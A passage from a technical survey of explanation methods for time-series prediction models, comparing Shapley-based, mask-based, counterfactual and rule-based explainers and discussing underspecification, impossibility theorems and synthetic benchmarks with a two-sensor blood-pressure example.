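$$\phi_a = \tfrac12(1-0) + \tfrac12(1-1) = \tfrac12, \qquad \phi_c = \tfrac12(1-0) + \tfrac12(1-1) = \tfrac12$$

Every query now describes a realistic patient, but the cuff gets half the credit even though the model never uses it. A model that used only the cuff would get the same scores. These scores would mislead an engineer who wanted to know what would happen if the cuff failed.

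*GRAIL* (Menadjiev, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes the choice similarly, saying that independent draws isolate what the model uses, while conditional draws credit information that the inputs share. Someone who wants to know which measurements carry information about the prediction might reasonably prefer conditional replacement. Independent replacement is the right test of faithfulness as defined here, but it relies on the model's outputs for inputs outside the training support.

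### From LIME and KernelSHAP to TimeSHAP

An exact Shapley calculation for $n$ inputs requires running the model on $2^n$ combinations of them. A MIMIC-III stay with 17 variables over 48 hours has 816 cells, so the exact calculation would take about $10^{245}$ runs. Practical methods sample the combinations and group the cells.

LIME, an early general-purpose explainer, makes many copies of the input with random pieces replaced and records the model's output for each. It then fits a linear regression that predicts the output from which pieces are present, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. Each piece's coefficient is its score. LIME does not account for time, so Tonekaboni and colleagues had to run it separately at every time step when comparing it with their own method.

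KernelSHAP uses the same procedure but chooses the weights so that the coefficients approximate Shapley values. A copy that keeps $|z|$ of $m$ pieces gets the weight

$$\pi(z) = \frac{m-1}{\binom{m}{|z|}\,|z|\,(m-|z|)}$$

With four pieces, a copy that keeps one or three of them has a weight of 0.25, and a copy that keeps two has 0.125. Copies that keep all four or none have infinite weight, so the regression must match those two outputs exactly.

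*TimeSHAP* (Bento, Saleiro and colleagues, 2020) adapts KernelSHAP to recurrent networks that detect bank fraud. Ordinary KernelSHAP changes only the latest row, so it would miss what the network carries over from earlier rows in its hidden state. TimeSHAP changes values throughout the series. It scores a time step by replacing the entire row with the training averages, and a variable by replacing its values at every time step.

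Long histories still produce too many combinations, so TimeSHAP first merges old rows. Working back from the latest row, it splits the series into an older and a newer part and computes the Shapley value of each, which takes four combinations. Once the older part's Shapley value falls below a threshold, TimeSHAP treats that part as a single piece. To score individual cells, it keeps separate the cells where an important row meets an important variable and combines the rest into a few groups. In an example with 60 rows and 10 variables, this reduces 600 cells to 13 pieces.

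Merging reduced the variation in the scores but did not make them stable. The median sequence in the fraud data had about 139 events, so even 32,000 sampled combinations covered a tiny fraction of the possible ones. The threshold that Bento and colleagues chose cut the median to 14 events and raised the share of sequences short enough for an exact calculation from 10% to 58%. The standard deviation of the scores across ten repeated runs fell from 1.71 to 0.98 times their mean, but variation that large still makes the scores an unreliable basis for a decision about one person.

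Scores averaged over many cases can be more useful. TimeSHAP gave high scores to clients' age, which prompted an audit that found more false alarms for older clients.

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence Techniques for Irregular Temporal Classification of Multidrug Resistance Acquisition* (2024) extends TimeSHAP to intensive-care models that make a prediction at every time step. The extended method explains each prediction using the steps up to that moment, so longer stays require more computation.

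TimeSHAP works with any model it can query, but each explanation takes thousands of queries, most of them on unrealistic inputs. For example, if a patient's pulse is fast and steady, replacing one hourly row with the training average produces a record in which the pulse slows for exactly one hour.

### How far a new reading moves the prediction

Tonekaboni and colleagues built their method, Feature Importance in Time (FIT), around a different quantity. When a new row of measurements arrives, the predicted probabilities change, and FIT measures how much of that change a single variable can account for. Its score for a set of variables $S$ at time $t$ is

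$$I(S,t) = \mathrm{KL}\big(p(y \mid X_{0:t}) \,\|\, p(y \mid X_{0:t-1})\big) - \mathrm{KL}\big(p(y \mid X_{0:t}) \,\|\, p(y \mid X_{0:t-1}, x_{S,t})\big)$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The first term is the total change since the last time step, and the second is the change that remains unexplained when only the variables in $S$ have arrived.

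FIT computes the unexplained part using a generator, a network trained to predict the next row from the past. FIT draws plausible values for the other variables from the generator, given the past and the new values of $S$. It then runs the model on each completed row and averages the predictions.

Suppose a patient's risk rises from 10% to 60%, a total change of 0.75 by this measure. If the new pulse reading alone would have raised the risk to 40%, it leaves 0.08 unexplained, so the pulse scores 0.67. If the new blood pressure alone would also have raised the risk to 40%, it gets the same score. The scores therefore don't add up to the total change. A variable can score below zero if its new value alone would have moved the prediction in the wrong direction.

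FIT explains changes in a prediction, so it is of little use when a risk is high but steady. If the prediction is the same as an hour ago, the total change is zero and no reading can get a positive score. FIT also scores a reading only by its effect on the prediction at the same time step, so it can miss effects that appear hours later.

Leung and colleagues designed Windowed Feature Importance in Time (WinIT) to catch such delays. Let $i(S)_a^b$ be how much the prediction at time $b$ changes when the explainer hides variable $S$ from time $a$ through $b$. The importance of the reading at time $a$ is then the difference

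$$I(S,a,b) = i(S)_a^b - i(S)_{a+1}^b$$

Suppose lactate rises at hour 10 and the model's predicted risk rises at hour 12. Hiding lactate from hour 10 on lowers the hour-12 risk by 40 points. Hiding it only from hour 11 on lowers the risk by 5 points, since the raised value at hour 10 remains visible. WinIT credits the hour-10 reading with the difference, 35 points. Hiding lactate from hour 9 on also lowers the risk by 40 points, so the hour-9 reading gets no credit. WinIT then averages each reading's effects over the predictions in a window.

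Both methods fill gaps with a generator, but the generators use different information, which matters for the two blood-pressure sensors. Suppose both sensors read 0 an hour ago and 1 now. To score the cuff, FIT generates an arterial reading that fits the cuff's new value, so the cuff appears to explain the entire change. FIT scores the arterial line the same way, so it also appears to explain the entire change.

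WinIT's generator uses only earlier rows. When WinIT hides the arterial line, the generator fills in a value close to 0 while the cuff still reads 1. WinIT correctly assigns all the importance to the arterial line, but it does this by querying the model on a combination of readings that cannot occur. Even with a good generator, then, one still has to choose between independent and conditional replacement.

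Both methods require training a generator and querying the model many times. For a 48-hour stay with 17 variables and a ten-hour window, WinIT evaluates about 7,400 combinations of variable, starting hour and prediction hour, with several random samples for each. Both methods also assume that the generator, trained on the old hospital's data, still produces realistic readings for new patients.

### Learning which cells to keep

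Mask methods search for a small part of the series that is enough to preserve the prediction. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2021), in *Explaining Time Series Predictions with Dynamic Masks*, introduced Dynamask, which gives every cell a number $m_{t,i}$ between 0 (hide) and 1 (keep). One version fades hidden cells into a moving average of the same variable:

$$\tilde{x}_{t,i} = m_{t,i}\,x_{t,i} + (1-m_{t,i})\,\mu_{t,i}$$

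Here $\mu_{t,i}$ is the average over a few time steps around $t$. Another version uses only past steps, and a third blurs the series more strongly where $m$ is lower. The software runs the model on the altered series and adjusts the mask by gradient descent. The objective penalises changes from the original prediction, departures from a chosen share of kept cells and, if the user wants a smooth map, jumps in the mask from one time step to the next. To get the smallest sufficient explanation, the user picks the smallest share of cells that still reproduces the prediction closely enough.

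Replacing a reading with the average of its neighbours keeps it within the patient's own range, but can't remove a condition that persists. If the pulse is 130 for twelve hours, its moving average in the middle of that period is also 130. Replacing those readings changes nothing, so the method may assign them no importance, however much the alarm depends on them.

Regular patterns cause the opposite error. Enguehard (2023), in *Learning Perturbations to Explain Time Series Predictions*, considers a series with evenly spaced spikes followed by a larger one. An ordinary spike probably doesn't matter, but blurring it breaks the pattern. If the model reacts to the break, the method marks the spike as important. *Failure Modes of Time Series Interpretability Algorithms for Critical Care Applications* (2025) also describes the reliance on nearby values as a limitation, because clinical series often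 depend on events much further back.

Enguehard's method, ExtremalMask, therefore learns the replacement together with the mask. A recurrent network $\mathrm{NN}$ reads the whole series in both directions and proposes a value for every cell. The objective is

$$\min_{m,\,\mathrm{NN}}\ \lambda_1\|m\|_1 + \lambda_2\|\mathrm{NN}(x)\|_1 + \mathcal{L}\big(f(x), f(\tilde{x})\big), \qquad \tilde{x} = m \odot x + (1-m)\odot \mathrm{NN}(x)$$

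The loss $\mathcal{L}$ keeps the prediction the same, and the penalty on $m$ keeps the mask small. The remaining penalty pulls the replacements towards zero unless another value helps to preserve the prediction. Without it, the network could copy the input, and the method could then replace every cell without changing the series and mark none as important.

This objective has no term that favors realistic replacements. Any values that preserve the prediction at a low penalty would satisfy it, including values no patient has, although Enguehard expects the network to replace a regular spike with another regular spike. *Explaining Time Series via Contrastive and Locally Sparse Perturbations* (2024) raises this concern about learned replacements. Its method trains the replacements to resemble series from contrasting cases while staying within the range of the data.

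*Failure Modes* reports that, on models of organ failure, both mask methods give smoother scores than other explainers, and that the scores rise as the failure approaches. These patterns make the scores plausible, but Dynamask can penalise jumps directly, so its smoothness may come from the explainer rather than the predictor.

Dynamask solves a new optimisation problem for each patient, and often several, to try different shares of kept cells. ExtremalMask avoids that search but must train a network to generate the replacement values. Both usually need gradients from the model, so they generally cannot explain a system that returns only a risk score.

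### Training an explainer once

In 2023, Queen, Hartvigsen and colleagues proposed TimeX in *Encoding Time-Series Explanations through Self-Supervised Model Behavior Consistency*. One network gives each cell a probability of being kept and draws a mask of zeros and ones from these probabilities. TimeX fills hidden cells with random values with the usual mean and spread for that variable and time step or, where the architecture allows, blocks attention to them. It trains a copy of the original model's encoder (the part that turns a series into an internal vector) to process the masked series, and never runs the original model on it.

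The copy is trained to imitate the original encoder. If the original places two patients close together, the copy should do the same with their masked versions, and it should preserve the relation between their predictions. Other loss terms limit how many cells the mask keeps and encourage connected stretches of time. Queen and colleagues use all-or-nothing masks because partial ones can leave the evidence in place. For example, a spike reduced to half its height may still be the highest point in the series.

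TimeX avoids a fixed model's unpredictable reactions to strange inputs, but it explains the original model only to the extent that the copy works the same way. In the two-sensor example, the copy could learn to predict from the cuff alone. It would match the original on every training patient, and the mask could highlight the cuff, which the original ignores. The error would appear only when the sensors disagreed.

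TimeX++, which first appeared in 2024, drops the imitation and queries the original model again, this time with altered series that a generator has made more realistic. In August 2026, *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations* extended it to counterfactuals. For attribution, the method works as follows:

1. A transformer produces a mask, with penalties for keeping too many cells and for breaking the mask into fragments.
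2. The method keeps the selected cells and fills the rest with random values drawn from the data, which gives a rough reference series.
3. A generator turns the original series and the mask into a smoother version, with penalties for moving away from the reference and for leaving the distribution of the data.
4. The original model makes a prediction from this version, and training pushes it towards the prediction for the real series.

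The generator receives the full original series, including the cells the mask is supposed to hide, so it could write some of the hidden evidence back into the altered version. The penalty for moving away from the reference discourages this but doesn't rule it out.

The claim that TimeX++ eliminates the problem of unrealistic inputs is also too strong. On four artificial datasets, its series were closer to the data than series filled with zeros or averages, by all three measures used. But how close a series is to the data depends on the measure. On one of the datasets, SeqComb-UV, random filling was the least realistic of the fixed choices by two measures but the most realistic of all, ahead of TimeX++, by the third (0.009 against 0.078, where lower is better).

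The networks are trained in advance, so each new explanation takes a single pass through them. This suits a ward that needs hourly explanations. But even the choice of important cells depends on the training population.

### Replacing whole regions of a heartbeat

A cardiologist reads an electrocardiogram (ECG) in named regions: the P wave, the QRS complex (the sharp spike when the main chambers contract) and the T wave. GRAIL, a method published by Menadjiev and colleagues in October 2026, scores these regions instead of single time steps. Each region has a few readable features, such as its level, trend and peak. GRAIL can also score a patient's age and sex on the same scale as the signal.

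When GRAIL removes a region, it replaces it with a generated curve that joins up with the signal on either side. It draws the features of this curve from normal heartbeats by default. It then computes Owen values, a version of Shapley values for grouped features, which divide the credit for the QRS complex among that complex's features. To reduce noise, GRAIL uses the same random numbers before and after it adds a feature, so the difference in output comes from the feature. Even with every feature present, the regenerated heartbeat differs slightly from the real one, and GRAIL gives that difference its own score.

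The common scale can show when a model relies on patient data outside the signal. In 40 explanations of a model that detects thickened heart muscle, age had an average score of 1.66, compared with 1.43 for the QRS complex. Age ranked highest in 62.5% of cases.

GRAIL replaces each region with a realistic one, but the regions may not fit together. For example, it can combine a diseased patient's QRS complex with a T wave typical of healthy people. In recordings with several leads, which record the same heart from different angles, the generator uses data only from the lead it is replacing, so one lead can show a different heartbeat from the others.

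Menadjiev and colleagues also found that their generator's predictions were less uncertain than they should be. The error in the predicted spread of values ranged from 0.23 to 0.40, where 0 means perfect agreement with the observed spread. Their comparison of GRAIL with other explainers depends on how they remove regions. When they regenerated the regions, GRAIL's scores on heartbeats had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the model's responses, and no other method exceeded 0.66. When they used less realistic filler, GRAIL reached 0.37, while WindowSHAP, a Shapley method for fixed stretches of time, reached 0.52.

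The exact version of GRAIL takes 17.9 seconds per heartbeat. A network trained to imitate it is about a thousand times faster but less faithful on ECGs. GRAIL also needs a person or another algorithm to mark the regions, and its scores were worse on five of six datasets when it found them itself.

### Counterfactuals from other patients

CoMTE generates counterfactual explanations for series with several variables. It looks for training examples that the model assigns to the desired class, copies whole variables from one of them into the current patient's series, and searches for the smallest set of variables that changes the prediction. For example, an explanation might be that the model would not have raised the alarm if the current patient had had the other patient's lactate and breathing rate.

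CoMTE copies each curve from an actual patient, but the resulting combination of curves may not be realistic. For example, it could replace one patient's systolic pressure with another's and leave the original diastolic pressure in place. In the two-sensor example, it would swap only the arterial line, which correctly identifies what the model uses but again requires the two sensors to disagree.

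Copying whole variables also gives coarse explanations. In tests from *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework*, CoMTE changed the prediction for every ECG, but because each ECG had only one variable, CoMTE replaced the entire heartbeat with one from another person's ECG.

The counterfactual version of TimeX++ changes only the cells inside its mask, about 8% of an ECG, but it reached the desired prediction in only 85% of cases. Another method, CONFETTI, succeeded in 98% of cases but changed 29% of the signal, and the model's average confidence in the new class was only 50.5%. Searches for small changes tend to stop at the boundary between classes, where a little noise can change the prediction back.

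CoMTE needs access to training records and a new search for every patient, whereas TimeX++ needs a trained generator. The counterfactual from either method shows what would change the model's prediction, not what would help the patient. For example, treatment that lowered lactate to the suggested level might stop the alarm without treating the infection.

### Rules that hold when everything else changes

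Anchors looks for a short rule that is enough to fix the prediction. It takes a rule $A$ that the current input $x$ satisfies, creates many altered inputs $z$ that also satisfy it, and accepts the rule if

$$P_{z \sim D(\cdot \mid A)}\big[f(z) = f(x)\big] \geq \tau$$

The distribution $D$ determines how the inputs outside the rule vary, usually by taking values from other records. The threshold $\tau$ is often 0.95. The search starts with an empty rule and adds one condition at a time. It keeps several promising candidates and uses most of its queries on those that are hardest to tell apart. Of the rules that meet the threshold, it selects the one that applies to the most inputs.

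This takes many queries per explanation, and a table of 816 cells has a huge number of possible conditions. So developers usually need to summarise the series first, for example as the highest pulse in the last six hours.

The choice of replacement values matters here as much as it does for Shapley values. The rule "IF the cuff reads high" fails if $D$ varies the two blood-pressure sensors independently, because the prediction changes with the arterial line. If $D$ keeps the sensors in agreement, the same rule passes with 100% precision, even though the model ignores the cuff.

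The stated precision applies only to inputs drawn from $D$. A new hospital can count how often the rule holds for its own patients, but if its two sensors also always agree, it can't tell from that count which sensor the model uses.

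## What theory says about explanations outside the training data

When two sensors always agree in the training data, many different models fit those data equally well. As before, let *a* be the reading from the arterial line and *c* the reading from the cuff, and compare

$$f(a,c) = a, \qquad g(a,c) = 2a - c$$

Let a be the arterial line reading and c the cuff reading. The models f(a, c) = a and g(a, c) = 2a − c give every training patient the same risk because a equals c throughout the training data. Their gradients differ, with (1, 0) for f and (2, −1) for g. If the cuff fails and reads 0 while the arterial line reads 1, f still returns 1, but g returns 2. Testing on more patients would not have revealed this difference as long as both sensors worked.

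The same is true of (1 + k)a − kc for any number k. With k = 10, the failed cuff pushes the output to 11. Training fixes only the sum of the two gradients, at 1, because this sum is the rate at which the output rises when both readings rise together. No training patient has readings that differ, so the data contain no information about the separate gradients. Some other part of the training procedure has to determine them. In a linear model, for example, a penalty on the squared weights would select 0.5a + 0.5c.

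Both gradients are faithful explanations, since f ignores the cuff and g subtracts it. An engineer who saw the −1 in g's gradient could ask why a higher cuff reading lowers the predicted risk, and find the fault before any cuff failed. Because g is linear, its gradient also gives the size of the error. A deep network can be nonlinear between (1, 1) and (1, 0), so its gradient at an ordinary patient may be a poor guide to its output when a sensor fails.

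### A forecaster that learned the wrong effect of insulin

Insulin lowers blood glucose and food raises it. But people with type 1 diabetes usually inject insulin when they eat, in doses almost proportional to the carbohydrates in the meal, so the two appear together in the training data, much as the two sensors' readings do. Prendin, Pavan and colleagues (2023), in *The importance of interpreting machine learning models for blood glucose prediction*, trained two LSTMs on six weeks of data from one patient and tested them on ten later days. Both networks used glucose readings, insulin and carbohydrates, but one had a fixed extra layer that first estimated how much insulin was still active in the body and how much of the food had yet to reach the blood.

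The plain network was slightly more accurate, with a root-mean-square error of 21.43 mg/dl 30 minutes ahead and 33.16 mg/dl 60 minutes ahead, against 21.67 and 33.45 for the network with the extra layer. The two networks' Shapley values differed much more. They showed insulin raising the predicted glucose at both horizons in the plain network, but mostly lowering it in the network with the extra layer.

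Prendin and colleagues then simulated what would happen if software used each network to recommend extra insulin. If glucose was above 180 mg/dl two hours after a meal, the software tried several doses $i$ and chose the one that minimised

$$J = (\hat g - 120)^2 + 10\, i^2$$

where $\hat g$ is the network's forecast for that dose. If a network predicts that insulin raises glucose, every dose looks harmful, and with the plain network the software never recommended any. With the other network it recommended a median of one injection per meal. The median share of time that the simulated patient spent in the target range rose from 60.9% to 80.7% when the software used 30-minute forecasts.

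The case shows that this kind of error can happen, but not how often. Prendin and colleagues designed the contrast themselves, and the dosing results come from five simulated post-meal periods. The simulator also models how the body absorbs insulin and food, which is the kind of knowledge the better network got from its extra layer. The team could recognise the error because the direction of insulin's effect is well known, and they stress that Shapley values reveal such errors only when combined with physiological knowledge. For many pairs of intensive-care measurements, the correct relationship is less well known.

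### Equally accurate models

The two glucose networks differed by design, but the random numbers used in training can also make networks differ. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) describes 15 recurrent networks that predict acute kidney injury, with five random seeds for each of three types of recurrent cell. They were trained on records from a set of 703,782 US veterans. Their scores on ordinary test data ranged narrowly from 34.59 to 36.61 on a measure of how well they found true cases without raising false alarms.

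The researchers then changed the test records. They shifted each patient's series to another time of day and removed blood tests that were not directly relevant to diagnosing kidney injury. Hospitals measure most patients' creatinine in the morning and take extra samples from patients who need closer monitoring, so the timing of a test partly reflects staff decisions. After the changes, the networks performed worse and their scores varied more from one network to another. Of two LSTMs that differed only in their random seed, one reacted far more strongly than the other, and the patients and times for which their alarms switched on or off were mostly different. An accurate explanation of how one network relied on timing would therefore have been wrong for the other.

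Networks that behave identically can still have different explanations. In *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) trained neural networks to imitate the same expert. They used a model checker, a program that works through every reachable state, to confirm that the networks always chose the same action, but the networks' gradients still ranked the inputs differently. This doesn't contradict implementation invariance, which concerns networks that agree on every possible input, not just the reachable ones. The paper also describes an earlier driving study, *Rashomon in the Streets* (2025), in which explanations for the same predicted actions differed greatly between models with similar validation scores.

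Forecasts leave even more room for disagreement, because an average error doesn't show when the errors occur. *Temporal Predictive Multiplicity* (Albini, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) proves how far two equally accurate forecasters can differ. If each has a mean squared error of 1 over 100 forecast values, one could be 10 too high at a single moment and the other 10 too low at that same moment, a difference of 20, with no errors elsewhere. In tests of 19 neural architectures on 11 datasets, networks with nearly equal errors often produced quite different forecasts, some of which moved in opposite directions.

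Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove in *The Attribution Impossibility* that when inputs are strongly correlated, no method can rank all of them by importance, stay faithful to each model and give the same ranking after retraining. Equally good models can rank such inputs in opposite orders, so a faithful ranking must change from one model to the next. The proof is four lines long and has been checked by computer.

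They suggest averaging Shapley values over at least 25 separately trained models and reporting ties. For the two sensors, averaging over models that use only the arterial line and models that use only the cuff would give each sensor half the credit. This tie is a reasonable summary of what the data support, but a hospital runs one particular model, and if that model is f, equal credit is incorrect for it.

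Small shifts do less damage to accuracy. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) proves that a model within ε/2 of the best possible loss stays within ε of it after a covariate shift if the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new data is at most ε²/8. For ε = 0.1 the limit is 0.00125, which would allow the cuff to fail for about one patient in 800. The guarantee covers only the average loss, so predictions for the affected patients could still be badly wrong. It doesn't cover explanations, but *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (2026) gives a similar bound for explainers built from learned features.

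### Simple models that imitate complex ones

A surrogate is a simple model fitted to imitate a complex one and used to explain it. Its fidelity is how closely its outputs match those of the complex model. The surrogate 0.5a + 0.5c matches f for every training patient, so its fidelity is perfect, but someone reading it would wrongly conclude that half of f's prediction comes from the cuff. When the cuff fails, the surrogate returns 0.5 and f returns 1. The surrogate also matches g perfectly in training, but is off by 1.5 when the cuff fails.

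Lakkaraju, Arsov and Bastani (2020), in *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations*, used an example much like this one to argue that developers should build explanations to withstand shifts. They fitted explanations of a five-layer network in one place and tested them in another, using bail records from two US states, school records from two districts and health records from two Californian counties. Fidelity was the share of people for whom the explanation and the network gave the same label. For the health records, which the network used to predict diabetes, the results were:

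| Explanation | Fidelity in the original county | Fidelity in the other county |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| SHAP (Shapley values) | 0.83 | 0.68 |
| MUSE (rules for the whole model) | 0.79 | 0.61 |
| Worst-case training, one logistic regression | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Worst-case training, several sets of rules | 0.84 | 0.78 |

The last two rows show their own method. Instead of minimising the average disagreement between the explanation E and the network B on the training data, it solves

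$$\min_E\ \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\ \ell\big(E(x+\delta),\,B(x+\delta)\big)\Big]$$

Here ℓ measures disagreement, and Δ contains small changes to a few inputs. For each training example, the method looks for the change that makes the explanation and the network disagree most, then adjusts the explanation to reduce that disagreement.

This method would work well for the two sensors because it queries the model outside the training data's support, where their readings disagree. If the surrogate for f is wa + (1 − w)c, moving only the arterial reading a by δ changes f by δ and the surrogate by wδ, a gap of (1 − w)|δ|. The gap disappears only when w = 1, so the method would recover f.

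Lakkaraju and colleagues changed the correlations, means and variances of the inputs in artificial data, one at a time. Changing the correlations lowered the fidelity of LIME and SHAP almost as much as that of MUSE, while the worst-case explanations lost less than 10% of their fidelity. LIME and SHAP lost less fidelity when the means or variances changed, and came closer to the worst-case method. This fits the sensor example, in which the error stays hidden until the correlation breaks.

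These results are limited evidence about patient monitoring. The data were tables without a time axis, and in the artificial tests the labels were random, so the networks had no real pattern to learn. The developer also has to choose Δ in advance. The shift caused by a sensor that reads two points low would probably fall within Δ, but the shift caused by a new treatment that changes the course of an illness might not. LIME and SHAP normally compute a new explanation for each patient, but the researchers combined several local explanations into a description of the whole model and reused it on the new data. The drop in fidelity shows the risk of reusing old explanations, and a newly computed one might do better.

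*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) proves that surrogates of complex models must fail somewhere. Suppose every linear model differs from the network by at least 0.2 at some input. Then any linear explanation, however accurate near one patient, must be off by at least 0.2 in some other neighbourhood. The theorem doesn't establish whether real patients fall in that neighbourhood. It also implies no failure for f, because a linear model can match f everywhere.

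In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) trained a small network to predict Californian house prices on data from the middle 80% of the income range, fitted a linear surrogate to it, and tested both on the lowest and highest 10%. The surrogate's fidelity, measured as R² (the share of the variation in the network's predictions that it reproduces), fell from about 0.65 for middle incomes to 0.289 for low ones. Eshbaugh attributes the fall to nonlinear behaviour in the network. But R² also falls when predictions within a group are more alike, even if the surrogate's errors are no larger, and this could account for some of it. Even a surrogate that keeps its fidelity under shift may give no sign that the network itself has failed.

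For high incomes, fidelity stayed near 0.65 while the network's error rose from 0.519 to 0.927. The surrogate's error was 0.841, so it predicted prices better than the network it imitated. Someone who monitored only fidelity would have missed the increase in the network's error. This is one small network on housing data, but the same problem could arise with other models because fidelity measures how closely the surrogate matches the network, not how accurately either predicts the outcome.

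### Impossibility theorems for attribution

Integrated gradients and Shapley values don't need a surrogate, but they reveal less about a model than people often assume. Suppose two models each have one input, lactate, scaled so that the baseline is 0 and the patient's value is 1. As lactate rises from 0 to 1, the first model's score rises steadily from 0 to 1, while the second's rises from 0 to 2 at the halfway point and then falls to 1. By completeness, lactate gets an attribution of +1 in both models, yet a little more lactate would raise the first model's score and lower the second's.

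*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version of this for methods that are both complete and linear. A method is linear in this sense if, when a model only adds up separate functions of each input, each input gets the score it would get on its own. Integrated gradients and Shapley values meet both conditions.

The theorem rests on two assumptions:

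1. The input can vary continuously around the patient's value, and the baseline includes values outside the range of changes that the user is asking about.
2. The class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest near the patient with simple piecewise linear behaviour further away. Neural networks of moderate size usually qualify.

Under these assumptions, for any attribution score and any local behaviour, some model has both. A user who wants to distinguish two behaviours, such as a risk that rises with lactate and one that falls with it, therefore cannot be sure of doing better than random guessing from the attribution alone. In the notation of diagnostic tests,

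$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

in the worst case over the possible models. A coin flip achieves equality.

Many questions about distribution shift are of the kind the theorem covers, though it isn't specifically about shift. For example, an engineer may ask what a sepsis model will do when a new oximeter reads two points lower. The answer depends on how the output changes near each patient's data, and the engineer can't determine that from the attribution of oxygen saturation.

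Bilodeau and colleagues also tested trained networks, since a worst-case result might not matter much for the networks developers use in practice. For each of five tabular and three image datasets, they used ten networks and checked whether attributions could be used to tell the direction of an input's effect or whether the model was sensitive to that input. Shapley values and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in nearly every test. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but not on images. None of the datasets contained time series, so it is unclear how far these results apply to hospital or driving models.

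The theorem leaves several options. If the model is linear, the usual attribution methods recover its behaviour exactly. The plain gradient is reliable for sufficiently small changes. Methods that are not both complete and linear, such as *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) for language models, fall outside the theorem, although this doesn't show that they work. Querying the model repeatedly also works if there is a limit on how steeply its output can change. Under one such limit, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 queries would reveal with over 90% probability whether a model responds to changes of up to 5% in ten inputs. Their formula gives five queries for a single input. The number of queries grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so an engineer could check one suspect sensor this way, but not all 816 cells of an intensive-care table. The simulated insulin software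 did something similar when it ran the network on each candidate dose.

Scoring correlated inputs as a group also avoids some of these difficulties. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for single inputs can fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated inputs, while scores for groups can succeed. In the sensor example, blood pressure as a whole correctly gets a score of 1 under both f and g. However, the group score doesn't show what happens when one sensor fails.

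All of this assumes that the developer is honest. But a developer can build a system to give misleading explanations, and *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) shows that outsiders may need an enormous number of queries to check them.

### Which explanations can warn of a shift

An engineer can use an explanation to predict that a model will fail on new inputs only if the explanation depends on how the model behaves on those inputs. The engineer can check this by comparing the explanations of the two sensor models, f and g. If they are the same, they don't show which model will fail when the cuff breaks.

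| Explanation | For f | For g |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (1, 0) | (2, −1) |
| Shapley values, independent replacement | (1, 0) | (2, −1) |
| Shapley values, conditional replacement | (½, ½) | (½, ½) |
| Surrogate fitted only to training patients | 0.5a + 0.5c fits | 0.5a + 0.5c fits |
| One score for both sensors | 1 | 1 |

Gradients and Shapley values with independent replacement can warn of a hidden dependence. The explanations in the other three rows cannot, and neither can rules tested only on realistic patients. So the off-support queries that make an explanation look unreliable also allow it to expose the dependence. Even then, the score of −1 shows only that g will go wrong if the cuff fails, not whether any cuff will fail.

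Explanations may also help to detect a shift that has already happened. In *Explanation Shift*, Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2023) compute Shapley values for old and new data and train a classifier to tell the two sets of values apart. If the classifier can't, the model is probably using its inputs as before. The method doesn't require outcomes, which in a hospital may arrive days later or never.

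In one test, a tree-based model learned to predict the product of two inputs. The correlation between the inputs then rose from 0 to 0.2, while each input's own distribution stayed the same. Statistical tests of each input separately detected no shift (p = 0.33 and 0.60), but tests of the Shapley value distributions did, with p-values below 10⁻¹⁴⁷. The method can also avoid flagging harmless shifts, because an input that the model doesn't use should always have a Shapley value of zero.

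That last advantage depends on the inputs being independent. These experiments used conditional Shapley values. For f, those values would change from (½, ½) to (1, 0) when the cuff failed, although f's prediction would still be correct. A monitoring system would report the shift, and an engineer would still have to find out whether it mattered.

Mougan and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't overcome the known limits on predicting a model's errors without outcome data. Under concept shift, for example, a new treatment could halve the death rate without changing the readings. Every explanation would then stay the same, but the predicted risks would be twice as high as they should be.

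## Tests with planted signals and with deleted inputs

The correct explanation is obvious for a model as simple as f(a, c) = a, but not for a trained network with thousands of weights, so researchers test explainers indirectly. One approach is to make artificial series with a signal in known places, train a network to detect it, and check whether the explainer highlights those places. The other is to delete the readings that the explainer ranks highest from real data and measure how much the prediction changes.

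### Scoring a map against a planted signal

Suppose an artificial dataset has three variables, labelled pulse, blood pressure and temperature, over four hours. All twelve cells contain random noise, but in the "sick" series the pulse is higher at hours 2 and 3. A network learns to recognise the sick series, and an explainer ranks the cells of one of them. Its first six choices are:

| Rank | Cell | Planted signal? | Precision so far | Recall so far |
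|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Temperature, hour 2 | No | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Pulse, hour 2 | Yes | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | Blood pressure, hour 2 | No | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 4 | Pulse, hour 3 | Yes | 0.50 | 1 |
| 5 | Temperature, hour 3 | No | 0.40 | 1 |
| 6 | Blood pressure, hour 3 | No | 0.33 | 1 |

Precision is the share of the chosen cells that contain the signal. Recall is the share of the signal's cells that the explainer chose. Both depend on where the list stops, so benchmarks combine many stopping points. The area under the precision curve (AUP) is roughly the average precision over the stopping points, which is 0.34 in this example. The area under the recall curve (AUR) is the average recall, which is 0.67. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC or AUPR) comes from plotting precision against recall. Here recall rises in two steps of one half, and precision is 0.5 at both, so the AUPRC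 is about 0.5. In a large table, a random ranking has an AUPRC close to the share of cells that contain the signal.

This explainer picked the right hours but could not distinguish the pulse from the other variables within them. Ismail, Gunady and colleagues found the same pattern in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions* (2020), the first systematic benchmark for series with several variables. Their series had 50 variables and 50 time steps. In most datasets, they added 1 to a known block of cells in one class and subtracted 1 from it in the other. They created 70 datasets by varying the block's size, position and movement and using seven kinds of background, such as random noise and sine waves.

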